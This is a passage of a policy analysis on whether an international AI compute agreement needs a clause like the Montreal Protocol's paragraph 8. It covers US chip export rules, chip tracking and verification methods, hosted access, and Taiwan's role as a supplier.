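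BIS kept enforcing the licence requirements that predated the rule. These covered about forty countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They also covered any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under US arms embargoes. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that such a company needed a licence wherever it operated.

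Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists China, Haiti and the Central African Republic in Group D:5. They are in the group because of arms embargoes, so Haitian companies would still need licences even if Haiti regulated AI as strictly as any other country.

### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) was one of the forty or so countries until July 2026, when a BIS rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), moved it into Country Group A:5. *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (National Law Review) describes this group as generally for close allies and partners. The UAE had agreed a framework for AI cooperation with the United States in May 2025.

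The new status did not open up the chip trade completely. An exporter still needs a licence to send advanced chips to the UAE unless the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list:

- UAE government agencies, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- two Emirati AI companies, G42 and Core42
- eight American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, with their subsidiaries

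An exporter needs no licence to ship servers that G42 and an Emirati ministry will share, but it needs one if an unlisted Emirati bank will also use some of them.

Other companies can ask BIS to add them. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. This is much quicker than the Montreal procedure, under which a state could wait a year for the next Meeting of the Parties. But the decision depends on a case-by-case assessment of American national security and foreign policy interests, and the applicant's compliance record is only part of that. The National Law Review calls the process "undefined", and even an Emirati company that met every security standard it knew of would have no claim to approval.

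The UAE, too, qualified on more than compliance. According to the Federal Register, BIS credited it with effective export controls but also cited its help in countering Iran, its role in Operation Epic Fury and its investment of more than $1 trillion in the United States. The law firm Crowell & Moring adds in *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (Mondaq) that chip access depended on the UAE's commitment to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure.

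Only the export controls directly affect whether chips will be smuggled to China. A poorer country with equally good customs officers but no military ties to Washington could not count on the same treatment. Under paragraph 8, the Montreal parties had to consider only whether the state complied and had reported its data.

The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. By then each company has to become a US company or apply for approval like any other company. The approvals resemble the short exemptions that late ratifiers of the Montreal Protocol received while they finished joining. But G42 would keep its access by changing its corporate nationality, and nothing the UAE did about AI would be enough to renew the approval.

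US rules divide advanced chips into two classes by performance. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* points out that the July regulation created a licence-free path only for the lower class. For the higher class, approved buyers at first relied on BIS's promise, in the preamble, not to enforce the licence requirement against them. In November, BIS added an exception for preapproved buyers of advanced chips to its regulations, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

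Saudi Arabia's arrangement was narrower. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. It approved the same quantity for G42 and required both companies to meet security and reporting conditions. Meeting such conditions allows a buyer to receive the chips it was promised but does not entitle it to more.

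### The rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 BIS replaced the Diffusion Rule with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule. Its main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power they could not buy. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from Macau or the arms-embargoed countries.

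The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an American measure of chip capability. TechCrunch estimates that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Linked sites count together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among them. If a data centre will not provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight.

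This part of the rule resembles the condition in paragraph 8 that a complying outsider must not supply other outsiders. A German data centre can buy American chips without a licence as long as it keeps its Chinese business below the threshold.

Data centres in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil do not get this treatment. BIS requires a licence for advanced chips sent there because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning buyers may pass the chips on to someone who is not allowed to buy them. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in all five countries if they file reports, which Katten says are monthly.

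The table applies these rules to five hypothetical data centres. All five have the same equipment and keep the same records, and none rents computing power to a Chinese company.

| Location | Owner | Licence needed for new advanced chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | German company | No |
| Malaysia | Malaysian company | Yes |
| Malaysia | American company | No, subject to reports |
| UAE | Emirati company not on the approved list | Yes |
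| UAE | G42 | No, until 6 April 2027 |

The Malaysian company behaves exactly like the German one and still needs a licence. BIS could reply that chips are more likely to leave Malaysia than Germany. Malaysia was trying to reduce that risk. In November its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. BIS put the country on the list that same month. It may have settled the list before the minister spoke, and Malaysia had only announced the requirement, so the listing does not show that BIS ignores good conduct. BIS has been more explicit about bad conduct, saying that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system.

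World trade law gives BIS less reason to treat equally careful countries alike than it gave the Montreal negotiators. Governments usually defend export controls on military grounds under GATT's Article XXI, a national security exception without Article XX's wording against unjustifiable discrimination. If the Montreal negotiators wrote paragraph 8 mainly to satisfy Article XX, the lack of such wording in Article XXI may be one reason the chip rules contain nothing like paragraph 8.

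Export controls handle Taiwan more easily than the Protocol did. Under another part of the November rule, chip factories need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized". Holland & Knight note that designers can be authorised only if they are headquartered in Country Groups A:1 or A:5 or in Taiwan, which leaves out Israel. American export rules apply to "destinations", so BIS could include Taiwan by name without deciding whether it is a state, which the Montreal parties never found a way to do.

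### Certification instead of membership

Two published proposals for an AI agreement would give some of these judgements to an international body. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, rather than companies or AI projects, for meeting international standards of oversight. States could then ban imports from uncertified jurisdictions if the goods' supply chains involve AI, and could stop exporting specialised chips to those jurisdictions. A jurisdiction might have to impose both bans to be certified itself, much as paragraph 8 required a complying non-party to observe Article 4.

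Under this plan, a country that failed to regulate AI properly would lose trade, whether or not it had signed an agreement. The Montreal Protocol applied that kind of test only to non-parties. Kazakhstan regained its HCFC trade by ratifying the Beijing Amendment while it was still over its limits. A certifier applying that kind of test would have turned it down.

The Financial Action Task Force, one of the proposal's models, sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses, including non-members. An AI organisation could similarly assess willing non-members and certify those that comply. A compliant non-member would then have a stronger claim than an applicant to BIS has, because it could show that it had met a published standard. The strength of that claim would depend on how precise the standard was and whether powerful members could influence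 the certifier.

The import ban would be harder to apply than the chip ban, because customs officers can at least look for chips. They could not tell by inspecting a machine part that an engineer had used AI to design it, just as they could not tell by inspecting a circuit board that a factory had cleaned it with CFC-113.

### A coalition against superintelligence

The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a stricter proposal in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues describe a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards AI far more capable than people. Members would cap the size of training runs, prohibit some research, track AI chips and verify what their owners were using them for.

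A single outsider could do much more harm to this agreement than to the Montreal Protocol. A country that kept making CFCs thinned the ozone layer somewhat, but the parties' own cuts still helped. Scher and colleagues fear that one successful attempt to build superintelligence could kill everyone, however carefully other countries behaved. Their draft therefore allows members to act against any state, member or not, if they have credible evidence that it is making such an attempt. The measures range from trade restrictions to military force as a last resort.

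These measures depend on conduct, so a country that stayed outside the coalition and trained no large AI models would have little reason to fear them. Selling it chips would still be risky, because the coalition's limits work only if members know where chips are and how they are used, and an outsider could put chips to a forbidden use soon after they arrived. The Montreal parties could accept a year-old figure for CFC consumption because one bad year did limited damage, but a coalition that accepted year-old figures on chip use might learn of a forbidden training run only after it had finished.

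## What an equivalent clause would need in an AI compute agreement

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted to prevent superintelligence has a trade ban like Article 4 but no equivalent of paragraph 8. Parties need approval from the coalition's technical body to sell AI chips to non-parties, and the draft sets a "presumption of denial" for these sales. The technical body could still approve a sale, but the draft lists no conditions a non-party could meet to earn approval.

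Rewritten for chips, paragraph 8 might read:

> Despite the ban on trade with non-parties, parties may supply AI chips and computing power to a state or separate customs territory outside this agreement if that state or territory has submitted data showing that it fully complies with the limits on training, the rules on registering and monitoring chips, and this article, and the agreement's governing body determines that it does.

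The table compares the two versions.

| Element | Montreal Protocol | Compute agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | A "State not party" | A state or separate customs territory |
| Rules to meet | Limits on producing and consuming each chemical | Limits on training runs, and monitoring of all but the smallest groups of chips |
| Data | Yearly production, imports and exports | Chips, data centres and large training runs, every 90 days |
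| Passing goods on | No trade with outsiders that do not comply | No resale of chips or rental of computing power to them |
| Who decides | The Meeting of the Parties | A technical body, under a council of parties |
| Term | Usually until the next yearly Meeting | 90 days |
| Renewal | A new request and a new decision | Lapses unless the latest data pass |

### The conditions and the decision

The clause could use the limits in the draft by Scher and colleagues, which bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those above 10²². An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Owners must also keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. An outside state could write these rules into its own law without signing the agreement.

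"Full compliance" would be harder to settle. The draft also prohibits research into better ways of training AI, so a state that kept every chip rule but let its universities publish such research would fail the test. The Montreal parties avoided a similar question in 2003, when Mexico wanted HCFCs but had used too many halons. Dropping research from the test would be risky. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall to a third each year, and research published in one country helps developers everywhere.

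Because of the same trend, the parties would probably have to lower the limits over time. Under the draft, the head of the technical body can change the limits immediately, for thirty days, if waiting would be dangerous. A compliant outsider would have to follow each change without having had any say in it.

The ban on passing chips on must also cover computing power, because a company can rent a chip over the internet without importing it. Chips are also easy to divert. A researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), interviewed in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026), explained that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. Tavenner cites one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. An outside government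 could therefore break this condition without knowing it. But unlike CFC-12, a chip has a serial number, so an inspector who finds one in the wrong country can often trace the buyer.

A yearly vote of all the parties would be too slow for granting or withdrawing exemptions. In the draft, the technical body does the daily work, and each member of an Executive Council can veto its decisions. The council would begin with only the United States and China. This would be faster than the Montreal procedure, but either country could block a compliant state's exemption for reasons unrelated to chips. The parties could require the council to decide by a fixed date and publish its reasons, which would at least make such a veto visible.

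### What would replace Article 7 data

Under the Montreal Protocol, states report totals in tonnes. A compute agreement would need information on which chips a state has, where its data centres are and what large training runs take place in them.

The draft requires each party to file a register of its chips, with their type, location and serial numbers where available, and to update it at least every 90 days. A party must also give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips count as working until the technical body certifies their destruction, so a government cannot hide chips by writing them off. An outside state could file the same kind of register, and the parties could compare it with chipmakers' sales records. This check would work best for new chips, because a few companies make nearly all of them and could report each one as it left the factory.

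Chips already in use are harder to account for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Knowing who owns a chip does not show where it is, and the large data centres that Epoch AI has identified house only 15 per cent of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

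Satellites can find large undeclared data centres, mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on one test, in which software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s uses the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. Electricity records help little at that size, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power.

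Intelligence agencies may do better than this public research, but the test did not involve governments trying to hide their data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the upper end of that range would be difficult.

Training runs are easiest to check at declared sites. Inspectors can install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this monitoring to be enough, because the inspectors' side can cut power to the whole site as a last resort. In a state outside the agreement, though, inspectors could stay only as long as the government let them, and cutting the power would need its cooperation.

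A state could also divide a forbidden run among several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together. Each site would then be too small for satellites to detect reliably.

The parties could therefore check an honest state's declaration much more thoroughly than the Implementation Committee checked CFC figures, but they could be much less sure that a dishonest state had declared everything.

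### Chips keep working after an exemption ends

A country with no CFC plants had to keep buying CFCs. Its factories needed them for every new refrigerator, and its mechanics needed them to refill equipment that leaked. If the parties did not renew its exemption, it would run short once it had used up its stocks. The risk of losing next year's supply therefore gave it a reason to comply this year.

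AI chips do not run out in this way. Suppose the parties certify a state for one year and it imports 50,000 chips, each able to carry out 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an H100. Chips rarely reach their top speed in training, so assume they average 40 per cent of it. In 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, they perform:

50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. The imported chips could do about eight times as many in 90 days, and would pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in 14 hours. Training methods have improved since GPT-4, so the same number of operations would produce a better model today.

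If the parties refuse to renew the certificate, they stop further imports, but the state keeps the 50,000 chips and any model it has trained on them. It could obey every rule until the last delivery and start a forbidden training run the next day.

The threat of non-renewal would still have some force because AI chips typically last only a few years, according to Scher and colleagues. If they last four years and the state replaces a quarter of them each year, it would lose a quarter of its capacity in the first year of a ban, whereas a country that imported all its CFCs would lose its entire new supply at once.

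### Staged deliveries

The parties could deliver the chips in batches and stop if the state broke the rules. But each batch adds to what the state already has, so the total matters more than the size of any one batch. The table uses the same speed and utilisation as the example.

| Chips the state holds | Operations in 90 days | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to match GPT-4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
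| 50,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 14 hours | 12 days |
| 12,500 | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 days | 46 days |
| 6,400 | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 4.5 days | 90 days |
| 320 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 90 days | 5 years |

After receiving a quarter of the order, the state could match the compute used to train GPT-4 in less than seven weeks. To keep the state from reaching 10²⁴ operations between two 90-day reports, the parties would have to limit it to about 320 chips in total. That might be enough for a university but not for a national AI industry.

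### Location checks

According to Tavenner, CSET's researchers compared five kinds of location check and found that only physical inspections and a method based on timing signals were secure and accurate enough. In the timing method, a trusted server sends a signal to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, because a busy network can also cause the delay.

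The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than the timing method in any of them. But the chip identifies itself with a secret key, and Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract it. A computer near the server could then respond in place of a chip that was somewhere else. They propose recognising each chip by small differences in its hardware instead, but have tested this only on a small scale.

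The United States may soon require location checks on exported chips. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, though Congress had not yet passed it. The version that a House committee approved in March would accept "periodic" on-site audits as one way to comply. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that inspections must be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the owner can move the evidence before inspectors arrive.

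In November, without waiting for the law, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in AI computing to install its Fleet Intelligence tool, which can report where chips are. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about 0.5 per cent of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counts.

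A compute agreement would also need a different rule from the Chip Security Act's about who sees location data. Under the Act, companies would keep the data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill. China would be unlikely to accept an American chipmaker's word that an American ally was complying.

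Even a perfect location check only shows where a chip is. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) notes that the checks in the bill could not switch off a diverted chip. In the example, all 50,000 chips might be exactly where the state said they would be, and the check would not show how they were being used.

### Licences that expire

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, told MIT Technology Review that he would propose a stricter law in 2027, Infobae reports. It would require each advanced chip to verify that it had a valid operating licence before connecting. If the parties to a compute agreement controlled the licences, they could stop a buyer's chips from working by refusing to renew them, which would hurt the buyer much as non-renewal hurt a CFC buyer.

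The licences would have to be very short. If the 50,000 chips had just received 30-day licences when the parties refused to renew the certificate, they could still perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice as many as GPT-4 needed. The licences would have to expire within 14 hours to keep the chips below 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors could catch a forbidden run sooner, unless the state had expelled them.

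Chipmakers would also have to build in controls that can withstand covert tampering by a capable state. Scher and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, estimate that these would take another two to five years to develop. Fitting them to existing chips might take one or two more. Some buyers would object to a chip that foreigners could turn off, and CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* questions whether built-in controls would preserve global trust in American technology.

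### Hosted access

The parties could also keep the chips in their own data centres and rent them to the outside state. If the state lost its certificate, the host could end its access the same day. The host's inspectors could see a forbidden run as it happened, without needing the outside state's permission to enter. Scher and colleagues' draft already allows non-parties to use chips this way, under monitoring, although they say the coalition could ban it if necessary.

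Hosting depends on knowing who the customer is. A customer can act for someone else, so the November 2026 US rule counts computing power used by any firm that trains models for a restricted company, according to Katten. Once a customer has downloaded a trained model, ending its access does not get the model back.

With hosting, the outside state never controls the chips. Its hospitals and ministries would have to process their data abroad, and the host could cut them off during an unrelated dispute. Many governments would accept this for a year or two while completing ratification, but fewer would accept it permanently.

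### Late ratifiers, excluded governments and refusers

The Montreal record is most useful as a guide for states that intend to join but are late in ratifying, since all fifteen exempted states were expected to ratify and did. It suggests that a short exemption can protect such a state's trade without stopping it from joining. Chip exports carry a different risk, because a government might decide against joining after it receives a large delivery. Hosted access suits this case well because it gives the state computing power while its parliament considers ratification, and leaves it with no chips if parliament votes no.

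There is much less evidence about governments that cannot join. The parties never decided whether Taiwan could use paragraph 8, and Taiwan kept trading because some governments read "State" literally and so did not apply the trade ban to it. A drafter can learn from this to choose a wider word than "State", but not how such a government would behave under a formal exemption.

No state that could have joined the Montreal Protocol but refused ever applied for the exemption while keeping to every limit, so its record does not show how the clause would work for such states. American waste trade under the Basel Convention shows that an exemption can last for decades, but a shipment of waste gives the buyer no lasting power to break the treaty. A state that refused to join but had its own AI chips would have that power. The parties would need to monitor it at least as closely as they monitored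 one another, but it might well have refused to join because it did not want foreign inspectors.

### Taiwan as a supplier

In the 1990s the parties to the Montreal Protocol worried about selling CFCs to Taiwan, but the parties to a compute agreement would also have to worry about buying chips from it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, the main processors in AI hardware. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins these processors to their memory, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative at a comparable scale.

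An agreement open only to states would leave Taiwan out. If it also copied the Montreal Protocol's ban on imports from non-parties, the parties would cut themselves off from most new AI chips. If they exempted Taiwan for a year at a time, they would lose access to those chips whenever they failed to agree on a renewal. Taiwan would know that they could hardly refuse to renew the exemption.

The parties would have some leverage over Taiwan's factories. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and two South Korean companies and one American company make the high-bandwidth memory. But if the parties withheld machines or memory, they would again reduce their own supply of chips.

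The draft by Scher and colleagues places restrictions on sales to "non-Party States or entities outside a Party State". That wording would cover Taiwan whether or not it is a state, unless China, as a party, claimed the island as part of its territory. China is also the government most likely to object to a determination about Taiwan, and it could block one because it would have a veto on the Executive Council. It had no veto at the Montreal meetings.

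Scher and colleagues suggest following the example of nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has said it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. It admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement for chips could avoid the question of statehood. It would also be practical, because probably only two or three factories make most AI chips, and inspectors could follow each chip from there to its first data centre.

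China might accept such an arrangement, because without it the parties could not tell how many chips the United States was receiving. Taiwan would have reason to hesitate, because the draft requires American and Chinese inspectors to be present at any site before a larger training run begins, and Taiwan would be unlikely to admit Chinese officials. It would more easily accept inspectors employed by an international agency, as in the nuclear arrangement.

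The arrangement would also need to be permanent, or at least last for many years, so the 90-day certificate given to a late ratifier would not work for Taiwan. If a factory broke the rules, the parties could stop importing chips from that factory until inspectors could account for its output, without banning all trade with the island.

### Whether to include such a clause

An exemption would bring more chips under inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that verification is most likely to fail because of hidden data centres. Each non-party that opens its sites to inspectors in return for chips leaves fewer places to search. Without an exemption, a non-party that obeys the limits gets no more chips than one that ignores them, so it has less reason to obey and more reason to buy from smugglers or help a rival chip industry grow.

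However, Scher and colleagues count the right to make and own chips as an incentive to join their coalition. If outsiders could have chips too, some governments might take the exemption instead of joining, like those in the earlier payoff example that preferred not to be bound. An outsider that accepted the limits, the register and the inspectors would have taken on most of a party's duties, so the parties could fairly ask why it would not sign. A single mistake could also do far more harm than one under the Montreal Protocol.

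These objections are strongest when the exemption lets a state import large numbers of chips. They are weaker for hosted access, which the parties can end at once, and they do not apply to Taiwan, whose factories the parties need. A sensible clause would therefore offer hosted access to any non-party that passed the test and deal with Taiwan in a separate agreement. It would limit exports to a few hundred chips per state until chipmakers had licences that reliably expire. Some governments that refuse to join would reject those terms because they want chips in their own territory, and the agreement would have to do without their cooperation.
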